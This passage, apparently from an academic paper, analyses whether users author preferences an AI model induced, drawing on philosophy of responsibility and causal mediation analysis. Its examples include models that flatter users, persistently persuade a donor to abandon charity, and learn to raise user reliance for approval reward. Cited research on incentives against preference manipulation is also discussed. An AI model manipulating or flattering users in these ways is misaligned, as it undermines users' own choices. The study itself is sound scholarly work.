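3. So manipulated people like Beth can be responsible, even though they fail to meet historicists' conditions.

An argument about childhood supports premise 1. Anyone who is responsible for anything must have been responsible for something for the first time. Suppose the first thing a small boy called Tony is responsible for is being kind to his sister. He can't have been responsible for shaping the character that made him kind, because then that shaping would have come first. So either Tony can be responsible while his character is pure luck, or nobody ever becomes responsible. Historicists don't accept the second option.

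To support premise 2, Cyr compares Tony with Beth. Beth is mentally healthy, reasons competently and understands the moral significance of what she does, which are the kinds of reasons we would give for holding Tony responsible. The main reason against holding her responsible is that she had no say in the character she acts from, but Tony had no say in his either.

Cyr considers three differences that a historicist might point to. Adults usually do more serious things than children, but Beth's first act after the brainwashing could be a minor lie to her father. Adults also have greater capacities, but that should make Beth more responsible than Tony, not less. Cyr also removes this difference by imagining Anton, an exact duplicate of Tony whose values were just installed by manipulators. The remaining difference is that Beth lost values she had shaped herself. Cyr replies that this also happens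 to people we hold responsible. In one of Nomy Arpaly's examples, proud party animals turn into proud hard workers, a change they put down to age or "the drying up of hormones".

### Replies open to historicists

Mele answered Cyr in *Moral responsibility and manipulation* (2020) and has developed the reply since. Like Mickey, the nice little boy in Mele's own example, Tony had a little control over his values before he was responsible for anything, whereas Anton had none over the values that manipulators gave him. Mele thinks this difference can matter, even though Tony had less control than responsibility requires.

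Cyr disagrees in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* (2023). He argues that if Tony isn't responsible for how he influenced his values, they are as much a matter of luck for him as if someone else had chosen them. This fits awkwardly with Cyr's claim that more control means less luck, since Tony's early control should then reduce his luck a little. Cyr could concede that Tony is slightly more responsible than Anton and still hold that both are responsible. He would only have to weaken premise 2, so that it denied only a difference large enough to remove responsibility altogether.

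In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021), McKenna instead suggests a historical requirement that applies to mature people but not to toddlers. On a view like this, Tony and Anton can both be responsible while Beth is not. Mele observes that the proposal is consistent with his own four-part rule, which doesn't apply to children as young as Anton.

The argument therefore depends on whether it matters that Beth lost a character she had made. Arpaly's examples are good evidence that it doesn't always matter. A historicist can reply that ageing usually gives people time to get used to their new values, whereas Beth woke up with hers.

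Cyr also claims that his view explains more. Historicists agree that Beth can become responsible eventually, and Mele thinks she could do so by embracing her new values after a year, much as Paul, the reformed father, might. Cyr asks why she couldn't embrace them on the first morning. He doesn't have to identify a later moment when she becomes responsible, because on his view she is slightly responsible from the start and becomes more so.

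His other example begins with Carl, the dieter who sees subliminal messages about snacks. Mele holds Carl responsible for giving in, but not Beth for her extra work. Cyr imagines a series of cases in which the influence on Carl grows gradually until it resembles Beth's brainwashing. Unless responsibility comes in degrees, it must vanish at some point in the series, and any point looks arbitrary. This is a problem only for historicists who reject degrees, and Cyr allows that Mele could accept them. Mele has suggested that someone with no responsibility for any part of the state of mind behind an action may lack "full-blown" responsibility for the action, which is quite close to Cyr's view of Beth.

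### Why Beth seems less responsible than Ann

Standard structuralists have to explain why Beth seems less responsible than Ann even though their present minds match. McKenna suggested that Ann is responsible for more things.

One person can be responsible for more things than another without being more responsible. Cyr illustrates this in *The Inescapability of Moral Luck* (2021) with a case from Michael Zimmerman. George shoots and kills Henry. Georg fires an identical shot at Henrik, but a large bird flies into the bullet's path. Only George is responsible for a death, but Zimmerman holds that the two are responsible to the same degree because the bird was outside Georg's control.

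Cyr thinks that Ann and Beth differ in degree as well. He compares Tony with Anthony, a boy with the same present mind who has at some point endorsed the value he places on being a friend to his sister. Each boy now does the same kindness for his sister. Anthony seems more responsible for the act itself, and McKenna's suggestion doesn't explain why.

Some structuralists don't share this judgment. Manuel Vargas imagines that manipulators give Beth evil values for a single day, and he judges her responsible for what she does that day even if she is her old self the next morning. Cyr thinks this counts against Vargas's view, but not decisively. Craig Agule instead attributes the unease to a conflict between blame and sympathy, both of which he thinks are fitting responses to someone like Beth. If he is right, we can explain the unease without supposing that she is any less responsible. Cyr replies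 that he can accept this explanation too.

The deeper disagreement is about what degrees of responsibility measure. Cyr thinks they measure control. He acknowledges an alternative that McKenna raises, that they measure quality of will, meaning the regard or ill will an action shows. Evil Beth shows as much ill will as someone who was always evil, so on this view the two are equally responsible. Cyr doesn't argue against it at length, and readers who find it attractive have little reason to give up standard structuralism.

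### How control reduces luck

Cyr's positive account starts from Aristotle's two conditions on voluntary action, knowledge and control. A person needs a minimum of each to be responsible at all, and above that minimum, the more she has, the more responsible she is. Cyr points out that control comes in degrees even over decisions, since it is easier to refuse a cookie when you are well rested. He also mentions films in which we soften towards a villain once we learn about his past.

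Cyr then argues that more luck means less control, so a person who had no control over her character has less control over the actions that come from it. This step is questionable, because a skilled archer seems to have the same control over her arrow whether she chose archery or her parents forced it on her. Cyr needs a kind of control that depends on how a person came to be as she is, and a structuralist can deny that such control adds anything to what she can do now. The villain's past might also affect only our sympathy, as Agule's explanation would suggest.

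If Cyr is right about control, people can reduce the part luck plays in their characters. They rarely choose their values directly, but their choices shape the values they have later, as Beth's did before the brainwashing. Chuck, the killer who made himself ruthless, did cruel things more often to stop feeling guilty about them. For Cyr, it is enough that a person could reasonably have foreseen that her actions would change her, even if she had no plan like Chuck's.

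None of this requires people to create themselves from nothing. Cyr follows Joel Feinberg, who says a child takes a growing part in shaping itself long before its character is complete. Beth is in a similar position after the brainwashing. She has a character she didn't choose and needs time and opportunities to make it more her own.

Those opportunities also depend partly on luck. Cyr imagines Charles, who sets out to harden himself exactly as Chuck did. A gust of wind spoils his shot, or he goes hunting several times and never meets an animal, so he doesn't become as cruel as Chuck. Cyr accepts that Chuck may be more blameworthy for what he does later, even though only luck separates them. He prefers this result to denying that people ever reduce the role of luck in their lives.

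### Changes too large to choose in advance

Marcela Herdova doubts that people have much control over their characters, because of what philosophers call transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which teaches a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and changes her preferences and plans.

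In *Barking Up the Wrong Tree* (2020), Herdova argues that every major change of character or values is an experience of this kind. A person can't access the reasons that would justify the change until she has gone through it. She can't act on those reasons beforehand, so she can't bring the change about rationally and intentionally. Herdova adds that if manipulation reduces or removes responsibility, so do these changes.

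Cyr agrees with the comparison and thinks it favours his view. He imagines a man who is responsible for his own despicable character, has a sudden religious conversion and then does something good. Cyr thinks the man deserves some credit, but much less than someone who worked to become good. Standard structuralists must give him full credit, and historicists must give him none if they accept that his conversion is no different from manipulation. Historicists needn't accept that, and those who care whether an influence bypassed someone's judgment will first want to know how the conversion happened.

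Cyr thinks that smaller changes are enough to reduce luck, even if nobody can rationally choose a major one. A cautious saver might become a bold investor over a long conversation with a model. In January she can't properly assess the investor she will be in December, but she can assess whether to move a tenth of her savings into shares that month, and in February she can look at how that went.

### Growing into an induced preference

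Cyr writes about responsibility, but his view extends naturally to authorship. If an action came from a preference the AI induced, the user's authorship of it would start low and grow as she tested, revised and lived with that preference.

How low the user's authorship starts depends on how much of the relevant part of her mind came from the model. The user who wants savings plan X because she has always disliked fees starts high, since she is acting mainly on a long-held value and only the information is new. The user who came to see caution as timid after a year of conversations starts much lower, because the model also influenced the values that support her wish.

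If the user has little authorship of an action, it doesn't follow that the model has the rest. The convert's luck reduces his credit for the good deed without giving that credit to anyone else. Similarly, if a user picked up a wish almost by accident from a model that had no preference about what she did, nobody is the author to a high degree.

On Cyr's account, she becomes more the author of her wish only by doing things that give her control over it. She might compare plan X with two others, put in half of what she first intended, or go through a bad month in the markets and decide to stay. If she joins and never thinks about it again, her authorship is much the same a year later.

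Often, though, she will think the wish over with the model that gave it to her. Her thinking may still count. Children examine their values in conversation with the parents who gave them those values, and Cyr counts childhood reflection as growth. Whether a user has a sceptical friend to talk to instead is also partly luck, and Cyr accepts luck of that sort.

A better question is whether the conversation could have led her to drop the wish if she had good reason to. Suppose that 100 users want plan X because of a model, and that 40 of them will need their money before the plan releases it. If they talk it over with a sceptical friend, 30 of those 40 change their minds. If they talk it over with the model instead, which reassures them about every doubt, only 4 do. In either case, the users who still want X can truthfully say that they thought about it carefully. But their circumstances affect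 the outcome much less when they talk to the model, so that conversation gives them much less control over their wish.

On this test, reflection with the same model counts to the extent that the model leaves the outcome to the user. A model that presents the case against X fairly, and would help her abandon the plan, could support her authorship as much as the friend does. To tell whether a model is like this, one would have to see what happens to users who have reason to change their minds, because a user's own feeling that she has thought it through isn't enough evidence.

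### Four users

To compare the views, consider four users whose wishes a model has influenced. All of them stand behind their wishes when the model acts.

- **The traveller** asks for a cheap flight. The model truthfully tells her that it has a nine-hour layover. She now wants a direct flight, and the model books one.
- **The investor** has accepted a model's suggestions for months without examining them. The first few happened to be bold, and the model then suggested more of whatever he accepted. He now likes to invest boldly, and the model buys risky shares for him.
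- **The letter writer** has drafted an angry letter to her sister and can't decide whether to send it. The model calls it brave and beautifully written, as it does most drafts. Flattered, she wants the letter sent, and the model sends it.
- **The donor** has given to charity for decades. Over several weeks of intense conversation, a model persuades him that charity is weakness, returning to the subject whenever he wavers. He asks it to cancel his donations, and it does.

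The table gives each view's most natural verdict on whether the user is the author. For causal sourcehood, it uses Deery and Nahmias's original version, which treats the strongest cause as the source.

| User | Structuralism | Historicism | History-sensitive structuralism | Causal sourcehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a high degree | Yes |
| Investor | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, to a low degree that can grow | Yes |
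| Letter writer | Yes | Historicists divide | Yes, to a somewhat reduced degree | Yes |
| Donor | Yes | Probably not | Yes, to a low degree that can grow | No, the model is the source |

The views agree about the traveller, even though her wish is an induced preference, because the model gave her a true fact and she judged it by a dislike of airports that she already had. If the model had invented the layover, the views would disagree about whether a wish that rests on a falsehood can be fully a person's own. Structuralists could still call the wish hers, while historicists such as Christman would expect her to reject it once she learned the truth. On Cyr's account, her ignorance could make her less responsible, because knowledge is one of the two conditions that he takes from Aristotle.

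Structuralists call the investor an author of his purchases because he likes his style and it fits how he now sees himself. Historicists hesitate because he never examined that style, though they disagree about whether he needed to. He had a chance to assess every suggestion, which satisfies a condition that requires only a fair opportunity. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, it matters whether he knew and accepted that he was leaving the decisions to the model. Cyr's verdict rests on a different premise, that control over how one's values formed adds to control over what one does now. A standard structuralist rejects this premise and would say that the investor is as fully an author of his purchases as someone who arrived at the same style by study.

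In the letter case, much depends on how long a state of mind has to last, because the writer may be ashamed by the next morning. Vargas's judgment about Beth's single evil day suggests that the writer's later shame wouldn't matter, since she meant the letter when she sent it. Mele's four-part rule doesn't excuse her either, because the flattery left her values intact and she could have used them to refuse. Christman's original test may not count the wish as her own, since she might well disown it on learning that the model praises nearly everything. For Cyr, her character is as much her own as before, but the flattery may have weakened her control that evening, much as tiredness makes it harder to refuse a cookie. Waiting overnight before sending the letter would restore most of that control.

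Under causal sourcehood, both the investor and the letter writer are the sources of what their models do, because neither model was aiming at the result. If the investor had turned down the early suggestions, his model would have offered safer ones. The writer's model would have praised her restraint just as warmly if she had torn up the letter.

The views differ most on the donor. Structuralists can call him an author of the cancellation if his new contempt for charity fits with his other attitudes and he can explain how he came to it. Most historicists will want to say that the donations expressed who he really was and that the cancellation doesn't. Mele's rule may not support that verdict, since the change took weeks and the donor kept coming back, but a condition based on fair opportunity could. Cyr disagrees with the historicists because of premise 2 of his argument, which treats the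 donor as equivalent to a child acting responsibly for the first time. Someone who thinks it matters that the donor lost values he had spent decades making his own should reject that premise and side with the historicists.

Causal sourcehood also denies that the donor is the author, but for a reason unrelated to his decades of giving. The model would have brought him back if he had wavered again, so its aim is a more stable cause of the cancellation than his wish. This assumes that someone else's aim can replace a person as the source of an action. Without that assumption, the model's persistence is a reason to count it as an author alongside him, and his degree of authorship depends on what he does with his new values from then on.

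## Which causes to vary and which to hold fixed

Structuralists and historicists disagree about the donor partly because they make different comparisons. A structuralist asks whether the model would still have cancelled his donations if he had wanted to keep them that day. A historicist also asks what he would have wanted if the model had never told him that charity is weakness. Answering these questions requires intervening on different variables in the causal diagram, and the answers can differ widely even when everyone agrees about the facts.

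### Four interventions on plan X

In the plan X example, the model's recommendation raises the share of users who want savings plan X from 20% to 80%. There are at least four ways to intervene on this example.

Setting the user's present wish (W) gives the attribution test's figure of 90 percentage points (95% minus 5%). This figure measures how faithfully the model carries out a wish the user already has, so it is the one a bank needs if it wants to know whether its model follows instructions. Some methods for personalising language models work in a similar way. *SteerX* (2025) scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how much more likely the user's history makes it, compared with an empty history. Because the history stands in for the user, if it includes months in which a model praised plan X, any resulting enthusiasm would count as the user's own taste.

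We can measure how much the model influenced the enrolment through the user by changing its earlier output (O) from the recommendation to a neutral description and letting the user's wish change as a result. The difference is again 54 percentage points (77% against 23%).

One can also change the earlier output while holding the wish fixed. A user who wants X has a 95% chance of X whichever text she read, and a user who wants Y has a 5% chance either way, so the difference is zero. This intervention tests whether the recommendation affected the enrolment by a route that bypasses the user, such as a note in the model's memory. It would be wrong to conclude from this result that the model had no influence, because the recommendation may have changed the wish. Anyone who argues that the recommendation made no difference because the customer already wanted X when she enrolled is making this mistake.

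The remaining option is to change what the user would have wanted unprompted (B) and let the effects follow. After a neutral description, users keep their original wish, so the difference is again 95% minus 5%, or 90 points. After the recommendation, a user who would have wanted X still has a 95% chance of ending up in X. A user who would have wanted Y has a 75% chance of wanting X instead, so her chance of ending up in X is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5%. The difference falls to 22.5 points. It measures how much a user's original wish still affects what happens to her.

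| Intervention | Difference in the chance of X | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Set the present wish | 90 points | Does the model do what the user now wants? |
| Change the earlier output and let the wish respond | 54 points | How much did the model influence the enrolment through the user? |
| Change the earlier output and hold the wish fixed | 0 points | Did the output affect the enrolment by any other route? |
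| Change the original wish after a neutral output | 90 points | How far does the original wish control the enrolment? |
| Change the original wish after the recommendation | 22.5 points | How much of that control is left? |

The 54 and the 22.5 reflect the same shift. For a user who would have wanted Y, the recommendation raises the chance of X by 67.5 points, from 5% to 72.5%. The original wish's control over the outcome falls by the same amount, from 90 points to 22.5. Since 80% of users would have wanted Y, the average effect of the recommendation is 0.80 × 67.5, or 54 points.

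The two measures can give very different results. For example, without the model, half of users might want X and half Y, and a model that always argues against the user's preference might persuade 40% of each group to switch. Half of users still want X, so the average effect of the model's output is zero, but only because its large influences in opposite directions cancel out. A user who would have wanted X now has a 59% chance of getting it, while a user who would have wanted Y has a 41% chance of getting X, so the original wish makes a difference of only 18 points.

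Varying the original wish requires a list of alternatives, and the choice of list can mislead. A model might respond well to users who want X or Y but steer everyone away from paying off their debts first, which a list of only X and Y would not reveal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) warns that having to specify a person's possible goals can distort the results, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others. If a list had ten savings plans and one entry for paying off debts, a model that obstructed only debt repayment would still score well on average. The paper considers treating every possible state of the world as a possible goal, which avoids writing the list by hand, but the result then depends on how finely the underlying model of the world divides those states.

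### Direct and indirect effects

The total effect of one variable on another is how much the second changes when we intervene on the first and let everything downstream respond. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes a direct effect, which follows the single arrow from the cause to the outcome, from an indirect effect, which passes through variables in between, known as mediators. In the plan X example, the recommendation's total effect is 54 points, all of it indirect, with the user's wish as the mediator.

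Holding a mediator fixed is often right. Pearl quotes an American court as saying that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Everything else includes the applicant's qualifications. If she has fewer of them because she went to a bad school, the employer isn't on trial for that. The plan X case is different because the model itself produced the mediator. A closer parallel would be an employer that refused to train women and then turned them down for promotion because they lacked training. Holding qualifications fixed would wrongly clear that employer too.

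There are two ways to hold a mediator fixed. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. To find the controlled direct effect, researchers would give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those on the drug with those off it. To find the natural direct effect, they would give each patient the drug but keep his aspirin at the dose he would have taken without the drug. If a patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug helps him only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect for him is zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not. To find the natural indirect effect, researchers would withhold the drug but give each patient the aspirin he would have taken on it.

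For a numerical example of these, we can add a direct arrow from the model's output to its action. Suppose recommending X makes the model more error-prone, so that among users who want Y, it mistakenly enrols 15% in X instead of 5%.

- **Total effect:** (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15) − 0.23 = 0.56
- **Natural direct effect**, with wishes as they would be after the neutral description: (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.15) − 0.23 = 0.08
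- **Natural indirect effect**, with the model as careful as it would be after the neutral description: 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54

The direct and indirect effects add up to 62 points, but the total effect is only 56, because the carelessness affects only users who want Y and the recommendation leaves fewer of them. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, the indirect effect is 54 points, and restoring the model's care after the recommendation would lower the chance of X by 2 points, so the total is 54 − (−2) = 56. The direct and indirect effects therefore aren't shares of the model's influence, and they are even less suitable as shares of authorship.

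A path-specific effect extends the idea to any selection of routes. We close some routes and measure the effect that remains. To close a route, we suppose that whatever lies along it responds to the old value of the cause, while everything along the open routes responds to the new one. For instance, the recommendation might change a user's wish by informing her about fees and by flattering her. To find the effect of the information alone, we suppose that she learned about the fees but felt only as flattered as the neutral description would have made her.

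### Training a system to leave preferences alone

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use path-specific effects to train AI systems. They worry that a recommender system can improve its results by making its users' tastes more predictable. Designing a better reward to prevent this is hard, because somebody would have to specify which tastes users ought to have. They call part of the world's state delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate influence, as a person's political beliefs might be. They aim to train systems that have no incentive to influence the delicate state.

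The method scores each possible action as if the delicate state had developed the way it would have after some default action. In symbols, leaving out the system's later decisions:

score(a) = E[U(a, Z(ā))]

Here a is the action being scored, ā is the default action, and Z is the delicate state, so Z(ā) is what the delicate state would have been after the default. U is whatever the system is rewarded for, and E is the average over chance. The score is the average reward the system would get if it took action a but people's preferences turned out as they would have after ā. This is a nested counterfactual, a "what if" inside another "what if".

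Suppose a developer rewards a model each time a user enrols in plan X. Ordinary training scores the recommendation at 0.77 and the neutral description at 0.23, so the model learns to recommend X. If the developer instead treats the user's wish as the delicate state and the neutral description as the default, the recommendation also scores 0.23, because only 20% of users would have wanted X after the default. Recommending X then earns the model no extra reward.

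The system can still respond to the delicate state. In a toy example from the paper, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path for a reward of 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1, because it scores the short path as if the person were still blocking it. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Likewise, a model trained this way can enrol a user in whatever plan she wants, including one that a newspaper article led her to want.

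A system with no incentive to influence someone can still influence them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The method slowed the change in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove.

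*MONA* (2025) uses the same theory of incentives but a simpler remedy, which avoids nested counterfactuals. Its agent optimises one step at a time, using an overseer's approval in place of longer-term results. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the state that immediately follows its action, but no later state. If recommending a plan and enrolling the user are separate steps, the agent has no incentive at the first step to make her easier to enrol at the second. It could still have an incentive to change her mind within a single step, if the reward for that step depends on her reaction.

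### From incentives to past actions

Farquhar and colleagues' method would give the wrong answer if we used it unchanged to attribute a past action. In the plan X example, it scores the recommendation and the neutral description equally, so the difference is zero, as it was when we changed the output and held the wish fixed. A designer wants this result, because it means the model can't raise its score by changing anyone's mind. But someone investigating an enrolment needs to measure that influence, and the method leaves out the 54 points that travel through the delicate state.

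Designers can also work with averages over many users, whereas attribution is often about one person. Suppose the model enrolled a woman who wanted X after reading the recommendation. In the example, the chance that she would have wanted X anyway is one in four, but that assumes the recommendation never puts anyone off. Suppose an experiment shows the recommendation to some users and the neutral description to others, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second want X. The recommendation could have produced this result by winning over 60 of every 100 users and losing none, or by winning over 70 and putting off 10 who would otherwise have wanted X. In the second case, only 10 of the 80 who now want X would have wanted it anyway, or one in eight. The result would also fit a recommendation that reversed everyone's wish, in which case none of the 80 would have wanted X without it.

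Even if the experiment had enough participants to measure the 54 points as precisely as we like, we would know only that this woman's chance is between zero and one in four. Asking users beforehand which plan they want would help, but the question itself might change what they want.

The model's part is easier to investigate, because one can run a model again with a different input. But *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is easy to predict the wrong thing. Earlier methods infer the chance factors behind each token the model wrote, then apply them in the new context. This always makes the original tokens more likely, even where they mean something else. In one example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, a lion approaches and option 2 is to face it. The earlier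 methods would raise the chance of option 2. Pona and colleagues instead classify the first choice as cautious and raise the chance of another cautious choice.

Attribution depends heavily on how we choose to classify the model's action. Suppose the model would have enrolled the woman in Y if she had wanted Y. Its action would then have been different if we classify it as enrolling her in X, but the same if we classify it as doing what she asked.

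### What experiments can't settle

A quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions we have allow only one value for it. The 54-point effect is identifiable from a simple experiment that assigns outputs at random. Natural direct and indirect effects are harder to identify because they combine two worlds, for example the model's behaviour after the recommendation and the wish the user would have had without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person. Researchers usually estimate these effects by assuming that the relevant quantities in the two worlds are statistically independent. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) calls that assumption "impossible to verify, even in principle" without making other assumptions that are just as problematic.

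Longer conversations add another obstacle. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify the effects their method needs beyond a single time step, because of what statisticians call a recanting witness. Suppose the recommendation prompts a user to ask about fees, and the answer changes what she later wants. Her question also affects the enrolment by a separate route, because the model infers from it that she is careful with money and picks the cheaper way to pay in. To close the route through her wish and leave the other open, we have to suppose that she asked the question as far as the payment is concerned but didn't ask it as far as her wish is concerned. No experiment can produce a user who did both. The designer of a simulation can calculate the answer from the rules she wrote for it, but we have no such rules for a real user.

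One response is the "recanting twin" method, which replaces the contradictory variable with a random draw from what similar people would have done. This gives slightly different effects that can be identified. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared these effects with the natural ones in four simulated scenarios. The two differed in sign in 5% to 43% of cases, and in which route mattered more in 15% to 56%. The two kinds of effect are equal in some simple linear models, but these scenarios were hard cases, in which the same route can push different people in opposite directions. Persuasion is probably a hard case too, since a pitch that wins over one user may annoy another.

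Path-specific effects can mislead even when we can calculate them. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI that suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override it. The goal is to measure how much of an early suggestion's effect passes through the clinician. One method is to hold the AI's later suggestions fixed and close the direct route from the early suggestion to the patient's condition. This always gives zero if the clinician ignores the suggestions and decides whether to override based only on the patient's condition, even though an early suggestion can change her later decisions by changing that condition. If we leave the direct route open, the calculation can give a nonzero effect through the clinician even when she never overrides anything.

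Their solution compares three worlds. In the first, the AI makes a different early suggestion and everyone responds naturally. In the second, events happen as they did. The third combines the AI's actual suggestions with the decisions the clinician would have made if the early suggestion had been different. To estimate the result, they have to assume that each variable's possible values can be ranked so that increasing the hidden chance factor behind the variable never lowers its rank. In their tests, a wrong ranking could make the estimates considerably less accurate.

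The later paper *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) applies similar tools to a single past episode, which brings it closer to attribution. In one simulated case, the treatment failed, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. The paper attributes 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. However, the clinician in this model follows a fixed rule for responding to each situation. The AI cannot change what she is trying to achieve, so the model cannot represent an induced preference.

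In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) varies only the user's reliance, meaning the share of her behaviour that follows the adviser's suggestions. Each message can raise her reliance a little, and an adviser rewarded for her approval may get more reward by raising it. In a small worked example, the best policy for such an adviser never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. Oberman also proves that every message will pass a check on how far it can move the user, relative to her current reliance, while her reliance keeps growing. For attribution, this means that finding little effect from changing one output doesn't show that the whole series had little effect, and testing that requires changing the series. Oberman leaves changes in what the user wants to future work.

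### A selective rule

If each intervention answers a different question, it makes sense to decide what to hold fixed by asking what we want to know. To check whether the model carried out the user's wish, we can take the way she formed it as given and vary only the wish. To check authorship, we have to let preference formation respond to changes in the model's output. But we shouldn't count every influence on her wish against her, or she would lose some authorship whenever a model taught her anything. A selective rule therefore leaves two kinds of route open, those by which the user learns and those by which the model responds to her own tastes. Only the rest of the model's influence counts against her authorship. (A structuralist would accept the check on execution and say that the other one measures influence, not authorship.)

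*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) offers a practical way to separate routes. It splits the cause into components, each with its own route, instead of imagining that one cause has different values along different routes. Where there is no recanting witness, ordinary interventions on the components can then replace the comparisons between worlds.

A recommendation is easy to split. Suppose it contains a true comparison of fees and an invented claim that most people of the user's age choose X. A company could show different parts to different users, with results like these:

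| What users read | Share who want X | Chance of enrolment in X |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | 20% | 23% |
| Fee comparison only | 50% | 50% |
| Invented claim only | 60% | 59% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

If reading about fees counts as learning, we should compare users who read about the fees and the invented claim with users who read only about the fees. The influence that counts against the user's authorship is then 27 points instead of 54. Comparing the invented claim on its own with the neutral description would give 36 points, because the claim persuades more people when they don't know the fees. The 27-point figure is better for judging authorship, since we want to know how much the claim changed what users wanted when they already knew the fees.

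For this calculation, we had to decide that the fee comparison was acceptable and the invented claim wasn't. Researchers who study discrimination face the same problem. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) observes that the natural indirect effect doesn't separate fair, explainable differences from indirect discrimination. For example, an employer might prefer applicants who have a relevant degree or live in certain postcodes, and an applicant's race could affect the decision through either preference. The measure includes both routes in the same way, so someone has to decide which preference is a good reason for hiring.

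### Separating learning from other influence

Even without a theory of legitimate influence, we can partly tell it from illegitimate influence by varying two more things, the facts and the user's tastes. Take the traveller who stopped wanting a cheap flight when the model told her about its nine-hour layover. If there had been no layover, an honest model wouldn't have mentioned one, and she would still have wanted the flight. If she had been happy to spend a day in an airport, she would have wanted the flight despite the layover. Her wish depends on both the facts and her tastes, as we would expect if she learned something. If the model invents layovers, her wish still depends on her tastes but no longer on the facts.

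Varying only her original wish would miss the difference. Nearly everyone who dislikes airports would end up wanting the direct flight whether or not the layover was real, so their original wish would have little effect in either case. A low figure like the 22.5 points for plan X is therefore a reason to look more closely at how the model changed people's minds, but it isn't enough to show that the model did anything wrong.

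Varying tastes also helps to separate two kinds of personalisation. One model learns what a customer cares about and recommends the plan that suits her. Another learns the same things but uses them to choose the pitch most likely to sell her plan X. If all customers follow the advice, changing a customer's tastes from those that suit X to those that suit plan Y lowers the chance that she chooses X by 90 points with the first model and by nothing with the second. We can see this difference only if we let the model's output respond to the change in tastes. If we held the recommendation fixed, we would miss everything the first model does to serve its customers.

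These checks still require someone to decide which omissions count, because no adviser can mention everything. A model might report the fees accurately and never mention that X locks up the customer's money for ten years. Her wish then depends on the fees but not on the lock-up. A reasonable standard is to count the omission of any fact that would have changed her mind. This standard depends on her own tastes instead of on a moral theory, but it would be laborious to apply because one would have to test many facts.

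It can also be hard to tell whether a user learned from advice or just followed it. Oberman contrasts a driver who takes whatever turn the assistant recommends with one who infers from the recommendation that there is traffic ahead and picks a route of her own. When both drivers take the recommended turn, their behaviour looks the same. A researcher could tell them apart by giving them bad advice and seeing who notices, but that would be irresponsible outside a simulation or a carefully supervised study.

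The hardest cases are those in which the model changes the user's tastes, as it did for the user who came to see cautious saving as timid after a year of conversations. We can't check whether her wish reflects her tastes without deciding whether to use her old tastes or her new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same structure. An AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want, but if he saw them, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Most readers will think that Bob's original preferences should count. But the influence may seem welcome if the AI instead exposes him to a kind of music he dislikes at first and later loves, even though all the numbers in the example stay the same.

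Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for serving people whose preferences change. They find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many settings. They conclude that the right standard may be "unidentifiable" from the formal structure alone. Unlike the recanting witness problem, this one would remain even if we knew every number in the model.

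The selective rule therefore can't replace a judgment about which changes of taste are acceptable. Farquhar and colleagues similarly describe deciding what is delicate as a complicated ethical decision. But the rule does show how much the judgment about taste affects the result. Someone who accepts the fee comparison as learning will put the influence that counts against the user at 27 points, while someone who thinks the model chose that comparison to mislead her may put it at 54. If a regulator would act on either figure, these two people don't need to agree. If only the larger figure would justify action, they should argue about the fee comparison, because more data on enrolments won't settle their disagreement.

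## What the user would have wanted without the model

To measure a model's influence, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the plan X example, the recommendation raised the chance of enrolment by 54 percentage points compared with a neutral description of the two savings plans. A different comparison, or baseline, could have given a different figure.

Whether a wish counts as an induced preference depends on what the user would have wanted without the model's earlier outputs. "Without" is ambiguous, because she might have used no model, a neutral model, or a human adviser instead. We could also compare the wish with what she actually wanted before she first used the model.

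### Four baselines for plan X

In the original example, nothing except the recommendation changed anyone's mind, so the choice of baseline hardly mattered. Suppose instead that plan X cuts its fees during the year. In January, before anyone has used the model, 20% of customers want X. By December, 80% of the model's users want it. Among similar customers who used no model, the share has risen to 35%, because some of them read about the fee cut in a newspaper. The share is 50% among customers who used an even-handed model that mentioned the new fees, and 70% among those who saw a human adviser at their bank.

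The model is as reliable as before, so each extra percentage point of users who want X adds 0.9 points to enrolment in X.

| Baseline | Share who want X | Effect on wishes | Effect on enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes before first contact | 20% | 60 points | 54 points |
| No model | 35% | 45 points | 40.5 points |
| Neutral model | 50% | 30 points | 27 points |
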